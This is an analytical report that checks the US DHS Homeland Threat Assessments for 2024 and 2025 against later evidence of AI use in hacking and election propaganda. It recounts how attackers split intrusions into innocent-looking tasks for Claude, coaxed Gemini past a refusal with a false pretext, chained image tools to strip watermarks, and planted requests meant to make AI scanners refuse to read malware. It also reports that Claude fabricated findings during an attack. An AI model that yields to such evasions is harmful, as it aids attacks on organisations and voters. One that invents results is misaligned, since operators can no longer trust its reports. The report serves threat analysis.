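# The US Homeland Threat Assessments for 2024 and 2025 on AI-Enabled Threats

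## What the assessments are and how their forecasts can be checked

The Homeland Threat Assessment (HTA) is a report in which the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) describes the main threats it expects the country to face over the coming year. The series began in 2020. Each edition is named for the year ahead, so the 2024 edition came out in September 2023 and the 2025 edition on October 2, 2024. In both, DHS expected generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio, video or computer code on request) to help hackers, foreign influence operations and people interfering in elections. In the 2025 edition, it added violent extremists. Both years are now over, so the forecasts can be checked against events, though the results depend heavily on how one reads the wording.

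### The office and its yearly report

DHS's Office of Intelligence and Analysis (I&A) prepares the HTA. The government set up the office after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Of the 18 members of the US intelligence community, it is the only one responsible for passing threat information to state, local, tribal and territorial governments (CBS News, *DHS to cut 75% of staff in its intelligence office*, 2025). Critics faulted it for gathering intelligence on journalists and protesters in 2020, and for failing to circulate warnings before the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021.

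The HTA serves those same local officials and police forces, and also the general public. Its public role grew with the 2024 edition. Until then, DHS had described the general level of terrorist threat in bulletins of its National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS). DHS announced in its *Homeland Threat Assessment* (2023) that the HTA would take over as the "primary regular mechanism" for this. DHS would keep the bulletins for specific or imminent threats and for changes in the threat level.

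In the 2024 edition's two-paragraph methodology note, DHS limits itself to "the most direct, pressing threats to our Homeland during the next year" and sorts them into four chapters based on its missions: public safety, border and immigration, critical infrastructure, and economic security. The 2025 edition appears to cover the same four areas, based on the summary that the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center quoted in *DHS report warns violent extremists pose threat to election workers* (2024). Other quotations from the 2025 edition also come from press reports, mainly one by MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet.

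The forecasts have a one-year horizon, which limits the events that count toward their accuracy. On a generous reading, the 2024 edition's forecasts run from September 2023 to the end of 2024, and the 2025 edition's run to the end of 2025. An AI-assisted attack in 2026 may show that DHS was concerned about the right threat, but it would not make a forecast for 2024 correct.

### How AI entered the two editions

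The 2024 edition has no chapter on AI. In the executive summary, DHS wrote that "technological advances", like climate change and natural disasters, could "compound many of these threats". Those threats came mostly from foreign states and hackers. The edition discusses AI in its passages on foreign propaganda, the 2024 election, attacks on infrastructure and espionage. In a box on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, DHS added that the use of AI in scientific research might lead, by design or by accident, to new compounds that endanger public health.

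The terrorism section does not mention AI. DHS did consider other technology there, discussing encrypted messaging and extremists' increasingly polished videos and magazines.

A year later DHS still treated AI mainly as something that added "layers of complexity to the threats we face", as quoted by MeriTalk. But DHS now also expected foreign terrorist organizations (FTOs) and domestic violent extremists (DVEs) to use AI. FTOs are foreign groups that the US government has designated as terrorist. DVE is DHS's term for a US-based person who pursues ideological goals through violence without direction or inspiration from an FTO.

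### Reports, enabling claims and forecasts

The two editions contain three kinds of statements about AI. Some report what had already happened. For example, DHS wrote in the 2024 edition that hackers "have begun testing the capabilities of AI-developed malware". Others describe what the technology makes possible, such as the claim that generative AI "enables the rapid creation of an endless supply" of better-written text. The rest are forecasts, such as the one that Russia, China and Iran "are likely to use AI technologies" to improve the "quality and breadth" of their campaigns to influence Americans.

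The year's events can prove only the forecasts wrong, because a forecast is a claim that something will happen by a certain date. A report may be wrong, but later events don't change whether it was accurate when DHS published it. An enabling claim is compatible with any amount of use of the new capability during the year, including none, although laboratory tests could refute it.

The assessments mix these kinds of claims, sometimes within a sentence. In the 2024 edition's chapter on infrastructure, DHS wrote that hackers have begun testing AI tools, and that these tools "have the potential to enable" larger and faster attacks. In the executive summary, DHS dropped that caution and wrote in the present tense that hackers use AI to develop tools "that allow them to compromise more victims". Someone who read only the summary would mistake a possibility for an established fact.

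### What "likely" means

Most of the 2024 edition's forecasts contain a word such as "likely". Analysts call words that express probability "estimative language". The CIA's Sherman Kent argued in *Words of Estimative Probability* that analysts should first decide how likely an event is and then find wording that "would convey to the reader our exact judgment".

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence community, set a standard scale for likelihood in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). When analysts express likelihood, they must use terms from one of two sets, and each term corresponds to a range of probabilities.

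| First set of terms | Second set of terms | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable, probably | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive strongly discourages analysts from mixing the two sets of terms, and requires those who do to add a disclaimer that the paired terms mean the same thing. DHS mixed them in the 2024 edition without a disclaimer. It wrote that foreign adversaries "likely will" continue to spread falsehoods, and in the next sentence that AI tools "probably will" help them do so. A reader who does not know the directive could easily think DHS was more confident in one forecast than the other. DHS does not define "likely", "probably"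 or "almost certainly" anywhere in the edition. It also uses "we expect", which is not on the directive's scale, and uses the same phrase in the 2025 edition's main forecast about hackers. Applying the directive's percentages to these forecasts is therefore an assumption, though a reasonable one, since I&A belongs to the community that the directive governs.

The directive tells analysts to state whether a major judgment continues earlier published analysis or departs from it. The 2024 edition does this for terrorism, describing the threat as largely unchanged since an NTAS bulletin of May 2023. But DHS did not record which of its own earlier forecasts had come true, and without that record outsiders cannot know how reliable its forecasts are when it calls something "likely".

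For example, suppose DHS makes ten forecasts with the word "likely" and means a probability of 55 to 80 percent. On average, between 5.5 and 8 of them should come true. Two, three or four misses would be consistent with that range, so one failed forecast proves very little.

Ten correct forecasts out of ten would be a stranger result. If each forecast had an 80 percent chance of coming true and they were independent, all ten would come true about 11 percent of the time (0.8^10 ≈ 0.107). At 55 percent each, this would happen about once in 400 attempts. But the AI forecasts are not independent. One development, the arrival of cheap and capable chatbots, could make most of them true together, so a perfect score would be less surprising than these figures suggest. It would still suggest that DHS had been too timid and should have written "very likely" or "almost certain". It might also mean that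 the forecasts were easy, since a prediction that adversaries will "continue" to do something they already do is unlikely to be wrong.

### Four tests and two obstacles

A tally also needs a rule for what counts as coming true. "Use AI to improve" is a loose phrase, and it helps to break it into four questions:

- Did adversaries adopt AI for the purpose that DHS named?
- Did it improve their work, so that a message persuaded more people or an intrusion succeeded more often?
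- Did it increase the volume of attacks, messages or plots?
- Did it cause more harm, in money, disrupted services, swayed voters or lives?

Whether criminals adopt AI, whether it makes their attacks more effective, whether they attack more often and whether they do more harm are separate questions, and a yes to one doesn't imply a yes to the next. For example, a gang that sends phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords, has adopted AI once it drafts an email with a chatbot. If the new emails fool a larger share of recipients, its work has improved. If it sends twice as many, the volume has grown, but spam filters may stop the extra emails and victims' total losses may stay the same.

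Most of the AI forecasts predict only adoption. A few predict more, such as the one about the "quality and breadth" of influence operations, which covers both improvement and volume. No AI forecast in the 2024 edition contains a number, so even for these broader forecasts, DHS did not specify how much improvement would make them correct.

The forecasts are hard to check because adversaries hide what they do, and the known cases come largely from those who were careless or unlucky enough to leave traces. A group that runs a downloaded model on its own computers, for example, leaves no log with any AI company. Known cases therefore set a minimum for adoption, and finding none would not show that adversaries weren't using AI. Changes over time can also mislead, because if investigators get better at spotting AI, its use will seem to rise even when it has not.

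The other obstacle is that nobody can observe the same year without AI. This hardly affects forecasts about adoption, but it makes forecasts about volume and harm much harder to check. DHS reports in the 2024 edition that known ransomware attacks in the United States, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment, rose by 47 percent between January 2020 and December 2022. Almost all of that period came before ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022. DHS also observed that hostile cyber activity had increased since the start of the war between Russia and Ukraine. A further rise in 2024 could therefore reflect the earlier trend, the war, AI or some mixture of them. A fall would be just as hard to interpret, because defenders use AI too. Experiments that compare AI-written messages with human ones can partly answer the question about improvement, but such clear comparisons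 are seldom available for harm.

### What became of the series

DHS has not published a 2026 edition that would revise or score these forecasts. In January 2026, the journalist Ken Klippenstein described a leaked draft in *Leaked Doc* (2026). The draft was marked "For Official Use Only" and kept the same four chapters. Klippenstein focused on its emphasis on domestic terrorism. He listed cyber threats and small drones among its other topics and did not mention AI, but he quoted only a few passages, so it is unclear whether the draft covers AI.

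The document was still unreleased in July 2026, when the Democratic minority on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee issued *Failure to Protect* (2026), which strongly criticizes the Trump administration's counterterrorism record. The minority found the draft broadly similar to the 2025 edition but objected to its priorities. *Failure to Protect* relies on Klippenstein's leak for its description of the draft, so it does not independently confirm the draft's contents.

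The bulletins that the HTA was meant to replace had lapsed too. DHS issued its last one in June 2025, and it expired that September, The Independent reported in *DHS hasn't published a threat report since Trump took office* (2026). According to a notice on the NTAS website, the lack of updates since February 17, 2026 was due to a lapse in federal funding, but HSToday considered that explanation insufficient in *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026). The wider intelligence community kept to its schedule. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), which is required by law, came out in March 2026 with a section on AI.

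I&A has shrunk since early 2025, when it had about 1,000 employees. That summer DHS planned to keep only 275, citing "redundant positions and non-critical programs", CBS News reported. Police associations and Jewish organizations protested, and DHS suspended the plan within days. It then turned to voluntary departures, which had reduced the staff to roughly 700 by October 2025, with a target of about 500, according to an unnamed person cited in Nextgov/FCW's *DHS intelligence office sent deferred resignation offers to shed staff* (2025). DHS replied that the office was "fully prepared to respond to any and all threats". The Senate committee's Democrats, drawing on a May 2026 briefing from I&A, also put the loss at 300 people, which suggests that the office was still well above 500.

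I&A's place in the department is also in question. The president's 2027 budget would merge its functions into the Office of the Secretary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis*. The Senate Democrats argue that this would expose its intelligence to political pressure. An administration official told Defense One (2026) that I&A would remain in the intelligence community and under ODNI's oversight. Congress must approve the merger, and the House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Homeland Security Subcommittee Mark* (2026), a draft spending bill from June, still gives I&A and the department's situational awareness office their own $355 million account.

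## AI in cyberattacks: the forecasts and the record

The 2024 edition has several passages on AI and hacking but only one forecast that covers both, which is that accessible AI tools "likely will bolster our adversaries' tactics". That phrase is broad enough to include propaganda. The edition's more specific statements describe current activity or possibilities rather than make forecasts. DHS wrote that the hackers who had begun testing AI-developed malware were trying it against "targets, including pipelines, railways, and other US critical infrastructure", and that the larger and faster attacks AI might allow could also be more efficient and more evasive. It also wrote that foreign spies were using AI for social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up information or access. DHS gave no examples, so outsiders can't check whether anyone tried AI malware on a pipeline or a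 railway.

A year later DHS was more definite. It expected hackers to keep using generative AI to improve their social engineering and to "incrementally enhance" their malware, exploits and vulnerability scanning tools, as MeriTalk quoted the 2025 edition. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a weak point in a system, and vulnerability scanning is the search for such weak points in other people's systems. DHS added that AI was already cutting the time and resources hackers needed for scanning and for writing phishing emails.

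In both editions, DHS treated AI as a way to make better tools and lures. That covers a hacker who asks a chatbot for help, and malware that AI has written or that queries an AI model while it runs. It doesn't really cover an AI agent (a program that carries out a long series of steps on its own) breaking into a network while a person supervises. Neither the 2024 edition's cyber passages nor the published quotations from the 2025 edition mention agents, which have been involved in the most serious cases since then.

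### Chatbots as assistants

State-backed hackers were using chatbots widely by the end of 2024. TechTarget reported that Google spent that year studying how they used its Gemini chatbot. SC Media's *Google reveals Gemini AI use by more than 40 state-sponsored APTs* reported that Google found more than 40 state-backed groups using it, from Iran, China, North Korea, Russia and at least 16 other countries. They used Gemini in every phase of an attack, but Google saw only "productivity gains" and no "novel capabilities".

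That is enough to make the 2024 forecast correct, since a hacker who works faster has, in some sense, better tactics. But it shows little about whether more break-ins succeeded.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described a maturing underground criminal market for AI tools, in which almost every notable product offered help with phishing. When the 2024 Homeland Threat Assessment came out, James McQuiggan of the security firm KnowBe4 had already called AI-written lures a "game changer" in Nextgov/FCW's *Nation-state actors are exploiting AI for discord and attacks, DHS warns*. Google's evidence covers what sellers advertise and what hackers ask for, but it doesn't show whether more people fall for the lures.

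DHS also wrote in the 2025 edition that attackers could get around the rules meant to stop chatbots from giving dangerous answers, and Google's cases support this. Gemini at first refused to help a group linked to China, but helped after the group claimed an innocent purpose. The group then used the same pretext repeatedly. Using a chatbot can also expose hackers. An Iranian state-backed group asked Gemini about a script that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key, and Google used the information to disrupt the group's campaign.

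### Malware that uses AI

It is hard to tell from a finished program whether AI helped write it. Malware that queries an AI model while it runs is easier to recognize. Google first saw hackers use such malware in a live operation in June 2025, when the Russian government's APT28 group deployed it against Ukraine. Once on a victim's computer, the program queried a publicly available model for commands to collect documents and system information.

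This was one of five malware families with new AI features that Google listed in November 2025. Google had seen three of them in real operations, though one of those only carried text intended to confuse defenders' AI tools. The remaining two families were experiments. One was designed to have Gemini rewrite its code, every hour in one version, so that antivirus software would not recognize it, but Google judged that it could not yet compromise a device. Adoption in 2025 was real but small, so "incrementally" was a fair description.

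The evidence on evasion and exploits grew in 2026. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described two malware families that hackers linked to Russia had used against Ukrainian organizations. Both contained AI-written filler code, apparently to make them look harmless. The filler in one checks 32 times whether daylight saving time is in effect. This shows that the hackers wanted to evade detection, but it doesn't show how often they succeeded.

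The same report describes the first case in which Google believed criminals had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, which attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The flaw was in a popular system administration tool and let attackers skip the second step of a two-step login, but only if they already had a valid password. Google had high confidence that AI was involved, partly because the code contained textbook-like explanations and an invented severity score. The criminals planned to use the exploit on a mass scale. Google alerted the vendor and may have stopped them in time, though their own mistakes probably also hindered them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). AI had therefore improved the criminals' tools in a way that DHS predicted, but a few months after the forecast year ended and with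 no known harm.

### Intrusions that AI agents carry out

In June 2025, Anthropic identified a hacker who used its Claude model throughout a series of intrusions but directed the work closely. Three months later, the company found a campaign that needed much less human direction. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes this campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that attacked about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

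The group's operators chose the targets. Software they had built then split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own and assigned them to copies of Claude. Claude looked for weak points, wrote and tested exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. The operators approved the important moves, such as going from scanning to attacking. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

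Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools. Its advantage was that a few people could run many intrusions at once. A human team of the same size would probably have broken into fewer organizations, but this is unproven.

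By 2026, criminals were also using AI agents to carry out attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026. In one case, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate accounts in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A Russian-speaking espionage group had agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it. Google's investigators traced a campaign in which a suspected criminal used agents to steal thousands of login credentials in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026).

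Google reported that it had seen no fully autonomous attack pipeline in use against real targets. This is largely consistent with Anthropic's cases, in which people still picked the targets and reviewed what the agents took. The two companies agree that humans are doing less, and differ mainly in emphasis.

Agent-run intrusions also seem to be a small part of AI misuse. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Most of the hackers were still using AI to prepare, with about two-thirds using Claude to develop malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 percent, had used it to move between computers inside a network, a typical step in a serious intrusion.

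### How far to trust the companies

Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell AI. Their reports about dangerous hackers are also advertisements for how capable their models are, and Anthropic used its account of the Chinese campaign to argue that defenders need Claude. After Anthropic's September 2026 report, The National (2026) quoted an unnamed user on X who complained that the company's claims "cannot be verified". A social media post is weak evidence by itself, but the complaint is largely fair for the Chinese campaign, because Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces for other investigators to look for. It based the 80 to 90 percent estimate on its own records of how fast and how often the group sent requests.

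Still, Anthropic is unlikely to have invented a story in which its own product hacked government agencies and fabricated results. The September 2026 report is also easier to check. It includes technical indicators for several groups, and Microsoft had independently described one method used by the Russian-speaking group that July. Google, a competitor with its own incident investigators, has reported the same shift toward agents. This evidence supports the broad trend well, but not the exact percentages.

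Anthropic's claim about skill is less well supported. It concluded that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", and CyberScoop summarized the report as showing that AI had removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. Some of the cases don't fit this well. The Russian-speaking group appears to be an established state espionage operation. Two members of a Chinese-speaking group that hunted for new exploits were undergraduates, but they were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company. A better example is a lone French-speaking activist who used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw and broke into at least four websites with it in spring 2026.

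The companies' records also leave out hackers who run their own copies of a model. Google suspects that one group linked to China did this inside cloud accounts it had broken into.

### Volume and harm

Agents let a single attacker go after more targets. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, repeating the same method with small changes. It is much less clear whether AI has increased the total number of attacks. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts they rated medium-risk or higher rose from 33 percent to 56 percent between the two halves of their study. But they included only accounts with enough detail to analyze, and they acknowledged that better detection may explain part of the rise. Their scores also measure how worrying an account's activity is, not whether an attack will succeed.

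The harm in individual cases is easier to see. ShinyHunters affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identification numbers and millions of payment card records. The Russian-speaking espionage group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. But ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts, and criminals were scanning the internet for careless companies long before they had AI. Anthropic tries to estimate how much harm AI added by looking at the speed, scale and depth of each operation, but it has no comparable set of attacks without AI.

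National loss figures don't show how much harm AI has caused either. In the 2024 edition, DHS put losses from email hacking schemes at more than $2.7 billion in 2022, and ransomware payments worldwide at at least $449.1 million in the first half of 2023. These are useful baselines from before criminals used AI widely. But a victim who wires money to a fraudster usually doesn't know whether a chatbot wrote the email, so a higher total in a later year would not show how much AI contributed. AI has been used in attacks that did serious damage, but its share of that damage is unknown.

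### Automation on the defending side

In the 2025 edition, DHS also wrote, more hopefully, that more automation "may help to more effectively counter persistent attacks" and reduce the strain on the people who defend networks. The word "may" makes this claim hard to prove false, but there is evidence for it. Google uses one AI agent to find software flaws and another to fix them automatically. Anthropic used Claude to analyze the huge amount of data from the Chinese campaign.

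Attackers have also targeted defenders' AI tools. Some malware that Google described in September 2026 contained extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons. The hackers probably hoped that an AI security scanner would refuse to read the file and miss the malicious code. Companies that adopt AI also give thieves something new to steal. ShinyHunters affiliates took victims' AI access keys and ran further attacks at the victims' expense. DHS had warned in the 2025 edition about the hazards of building AI into critical systems, though its example was manipulated training data.

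Anthropic argued that, "at least in theory", the Russian-speaking group's self-repairing malware has shifted the burden back onto defenders, because blocking a tool no longer slows the attacker down for long. Nobody has yet published a good measure of whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI overall.

### Was the change "incremental"?

Most hackers in 2025 used AI mainly to work more productively, as DHS had expected. Sandra Joyce, a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence, wrote late that year that attackers had moved beyond productivity gains, but only to "experimenting" with new AI malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group's February 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* still described productivity gains in the last quarter of 2025, in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development, which are close to the areas DHS had listed. The big exception was the Chinese campaign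 of September 2025, in which the group handed most of the work to AI, going beyond the somewhat better tools DHS had expected.

The word fits 2026 less well. Fortune reported, in a passage reposted by beSpacific, that Anthropic's most capable models had become so good at hacking that the company delayed the rollout of one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, in April over fears of misuse. Guru and colleagues described the model's ability to find and exploit flaws as approaching that of the most skilled human researchers. Anthropic studied these abilities through Project Glasswing before any wider release.

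But DHS was forecasting what hackers would do, and the hackers in the cyber cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 had used only its less capable models. Mythos is better evidence of what hackers may soon have. Google still saw gradual change in actual use in September 2026, SecurityBrief Asia reported. In Guru and colleagues' sample, the typical account used AI for 16 different hacking techniques in each half of the year. "Incrementally" may therefore still describe the average hacker, but it had come to understate the change among the most advanced groups, where AI agents were now doing work that had recently required a team.

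The wider intelligence community was more reserved than DHS. In its March 2026 threat assessment, four months after Anthropic published its account of the Chinese campaign, ODNI wrote only that AI has "the potential" to influence offensive and defensive cyber operations. The cyber chapter calls China the most active and persistent threat to US networks and notes that ransomware groups are shifting to faster, high-volume attacks, but it does not mention AI. The public assessment is short and leaves out classified material, so the omission doesn't show that the agencies doubted the companies' accounts. Still, a local official would have learned less about how hackers use AI from its AI and cyber chapters than from the DHS edition of October 2024.

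## AI in foreign influence operations and elections: the forecasts and the record

DHS was more specific about propaganda than about hacking. In the 2024 edition, it expected Russia, China and Iran to use AI and to try to exploit the 2024 election.

DHS defines three kinds of harmful information in a footnote to that edition. Misinformation is false or misleading information that people spread, with or without intent to deceive. Disinformation is false or misleading information that someone creates or spreads to deceive. Malinformation is accurate information that someone uses maliciously, for example by taking it out of context. Generative AI is mainly useful for disinformation, since a forger has to produce something new. Hackers who steal a campaign's emails and leak the damaging ones are spreading malinformation, and they don't need AI to write anything because the emails are real.

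A foreign state can try to influence voters, for example by spreading lies about a candidate, or interfere with the election itself, for example by breaking into a registration database. DHS discussed both in one box of the 2024 edition, but the only forecast there that mentions AI is about influence. DHS expected hackers to target election systems by looking for badly configured websites and sending deceptive emails and texts to state officials. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, wrote in *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) that there is no evidence that a foreign government has ever affected US voting machines or vote counts.

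### The forecasts for Russia, China and Iran

DHS published the 2025 edition five weeks before the presidential election, so the edition partly described a campaign already under way. The table draws on the 2024 edition itself and, for the 2025 edition, on quotations in MeriTalk and the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah.

| Country | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Likely to keep using covert websites, bots and trolls; had used new AI "in select cases" | Expected to keep using generative AI to improve the "scale and scope" of its influence work |
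| China | Likely to keep refining its tactics, which included state media and coordinated fake accounts | Same AI forecast as for Russia |
| Iran | Likely to use social media and fake websites | "Increasingly aggressive"; not named in the quoted AI forecast |
| All three | Likely to use AI to improve "quality and breadth" | "Adversarial states" will continue to use AI |

DHS qualified its 2023 forecast with "likely", but a year later it wrote more confidently that hostile states "will continue" to use AI, because the technology makes it easier to personalize credible messages and send them to more people. By then it also had a stronger example, in which Russian operatives had used generative AI to build websites that imitated American news outlets.

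The examples in the 2024 edition were weaker. In April 2023, a news site controlled by the Chinese government used a generative AI platform to push a false story that the United States was running a laboratory in Kazakhstan to make biological weapons for use against China. The story had circulated before, and AI helped to repackage it. In June 2023, an account belonging to the Russian state broadcaster RT shared a deepfake (an AI-made or AI-altered recording of a real person saying or doing something they did not) that mocked President Biden and other Western leaders. Both cases show that states had tried the technology, but DHS didn't report how many Americans saw either one.

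In a bulletin of May 17, 2024, quoted in *DHS warns of threats to election posed by artificial intelligence* (Margolin and Pezenik, 2024), DHS wrote that generative AI "likely" gave foreign and domestic actors "enhanced opportunities for interference". Despite the word "likely", this is a claim about what AI makes possible, not about how probable interference is. But DHS also described concrete dangers, such as a fake recording that tells voters their polling station has closed. It stressed timing too, because a fake that appears just before a vote can do damage before officials correct it.

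### The argument behind the warnings

DHS does not spell out how better propaganda would harm the country, but its warnings imply an argument in four steps:

1. Generative AI makes convincing content cheaper to produce.
2. Foreign states use it on American audiences.
3. More Americans therefore see the states' messages and believe them.
4. Some of them change their vote, or lose trust in elections.

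The forecasts are mostly about production and use, not persuasion or harm.

### Does AI make propaganda cheaper and better?

The most direct evidence comes from DCWeekly, a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet. It began using AI to write articles in September 2023, the same month DHS published the 2024 edition. *Generative propaganda* (2025), by Morgan Wack and colleagues in PNAS Nexus, compares the site's output before and after the change. The site published more articles afterwards and covered a wider range of subjects. Survey participants found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the older ones.

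This only partly fits DHS's phrase "quality and breadth", because breadth increased but quality stayed the same as output grew. Steady quality is still useful to a propagandist, since mass production usually makes writing worse. But a before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes at the site in the same months, and a survey can't show how many people read the articles outside the survey.

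Between February and August 2026, Brennan Center researchers asked AI tools for images showing false evidence of election fraud. Every tool produced some convincing fakes, as Ahmed (2026) recounts in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*. The fakes included a forged federal memo about millions of ineligible voters and a picture of a fictitious raid on a voter registration drive. The researchers also asked chatbots to write a hundred prompts for producing such fakes in bulk. Most refused, but Grok complied, Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center told Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*.

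The safeguards often failed because people could get around them in stages. One version of ChatGPT would make a fake Homeland Security memo only with a watermark labeling it as fictional, but a faster version then removed the watermark on request. Runway, a video and image generator, replaced the ballots in a fraud scene with ordinary mail, and Gemini then put the ballots back.

*The Second AI Election* (Norden and Harris, 2026), published in September, reports that testers easily bypassed the election safeguards of six popular models. It shares an author, Norden, with the Brennan Center's work, so it should not count as independent confirmation of the center's results. The center repeated its image tests in October, and *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports real safety improvements at only one of the companies. ChatGPT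 had begun to answer the fraud prompts with cartoons, but Gemini had dropped its visible watermark, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order that it had refused to make in April.

These tests support the claim that AI makes forgery cheap, but they don't show that foreign states used these tools or that anyone would have believed the forgeries.

### Hard cases from 2024

An American political consultant, Steve Kramer, commissioned the best-known AI deception of the 2024 campaign. On the eve of the New Hampshire primary in January, voters received a robocall that imitated Biden's voice and told them to "save your vote" for November. DHS cited the call in its May bulletin. The case supports the bulletin, which covered domestic actors, but not the forecasts about Russia, China and Iran. It also falls between influence and interference, since the call was meant to keep people from voting rather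 than to promote a candidate. Biden won the primary, but nobody knows how many people the call kept at home.

Russia's fake news sites fit the forecasts much better. Besides DCWeekly, there was Doppelganger, an operation the Justice Department accused of creating fake websites with divisive stories, according to PBS's *U.S. cybersecurity officials warn of foreign efforts to sow doubt and chaos*. Fake websites are older than generative AI, but AI added a cheap way to fill them.

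Some of the most successful Russian fakes barely needed AI. In a video from September 2024, a woman falsely claimed that Kamala Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run. Microsoft attributed the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group, and concluded that the group had staged it with an actor. If the group had access to AI and still preferred an actor, a lack of AI was not what had limited its operation.

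Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made a broader version of this argument for the Knight First Amendment Institute in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). They reviewed all 78 cases that WIRED had collected from elections around the world in 2024 and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For the deceptive ones, they estimated the cost of making similar content without AI and concluded that it would have been low. Their sample contains only cases that journalists noticed, so it may leave out the best fakes. It does show that many "election deepfakes" were not attempts at fraud, so a simple count of them would overstate the problem.

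### Did people see it, and did it persuade them?

Meta reported in December 2024 that AI content had made up less than 1 percent of the election, political and social misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms during that year's major elections. This is the best-known evidence that AI did not flood the 2024 campaign. However, it is Meta's count of its own platforms and covers only items that fact-checkers picked up, so it omits fakes that fooled them or were shared in private chats.

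Experiments give a better idea of what AI could do. In one set, people talked with chatbots that argued for a candidate. According to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, the bots moved candidate preferences by up to 10 percentage points in Canada and Poland, three times as far as in the United States, which implies a shift of roughly three points among Americans. David Rand, one of the researchers, suggested that the effect was smaller there because voters already knew the candidates well and had heard a lot about the campaign.

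Three points would decide many elections, but a foreign state can't easily reproduce the experiment's conditions. The participants had agreed to a conversation about politics and paid attention to it, while someone scrolling past a fake news story gives it a few seconds. The results therefore apply more to a future in which propagandists run persuasive chatbots than to the websites and videos of 2024. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but leaves open whether the campaigns change public opinion.

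### Why a small visible effect does not prove there was none

Close elections can be decided by shifts too small for surveys to detect. If a propaganda campaign moved half a percent of voters, researchers would need to poll about 77,000 people before it and another 77,000 after it just to bring the margin of error on the change down to half a point. Most polls have around a thousand respondents. Even polls of 77,000 would not show whether the propaganda, the economy or a bad debate had moved people.

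The effect on trust is even harder to assess. A voter who has heard a lot about deepfakes may doubt real recordings without ever having seen a fake. In an eight-country survey cited in the Knight Institute essay *Don't Panic Yet*, 84 percent of respondents said they worried about AI-made fakes. The known cases could not plausibly have fooled nearly that many people, so some of the damage to trust may come from warnings about AI, including those from DHS.

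The 2024 record can rule out an obvious, large effect of foreign AI propaganda on votes, but not a small one. This is not evidence that the propaganda changed votes, and DHS's forecasts did not depend on an effect of either size.

### The 2026 midterms

The midterms of November 3, 2026 fell outside the 2025 edition's forecast year, but they show where the threat was heading.

In October, OpenAI reported that it had stopped an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write articles for them. The operatives aimed to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world, according to Ahmed, and some legitimate outlets published them. This is stronger evidence of reach than a fake website with no readers, because the stories gained credibility from appearing in real publications. Because the targets were worldwide, it is unclear how much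 of the operation related to the midterms.

US intelligence was similarly uncertain. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) cites sources who said Russia was the most aggressive of the three countries online. Foreign operatives had used chatbots to plan large propaganda campaigns elsewhere, but it was unclear whether they were doing so for the midterms.

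The clearest case was a video, probably AI-generated, that appeared on October 20, the day after early voting began in Texas. It falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in a day before X suspended the account. The research company Graphika and others linked it to Storm-1516, the group that had used an actor against Harris. In 2024, the group had made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

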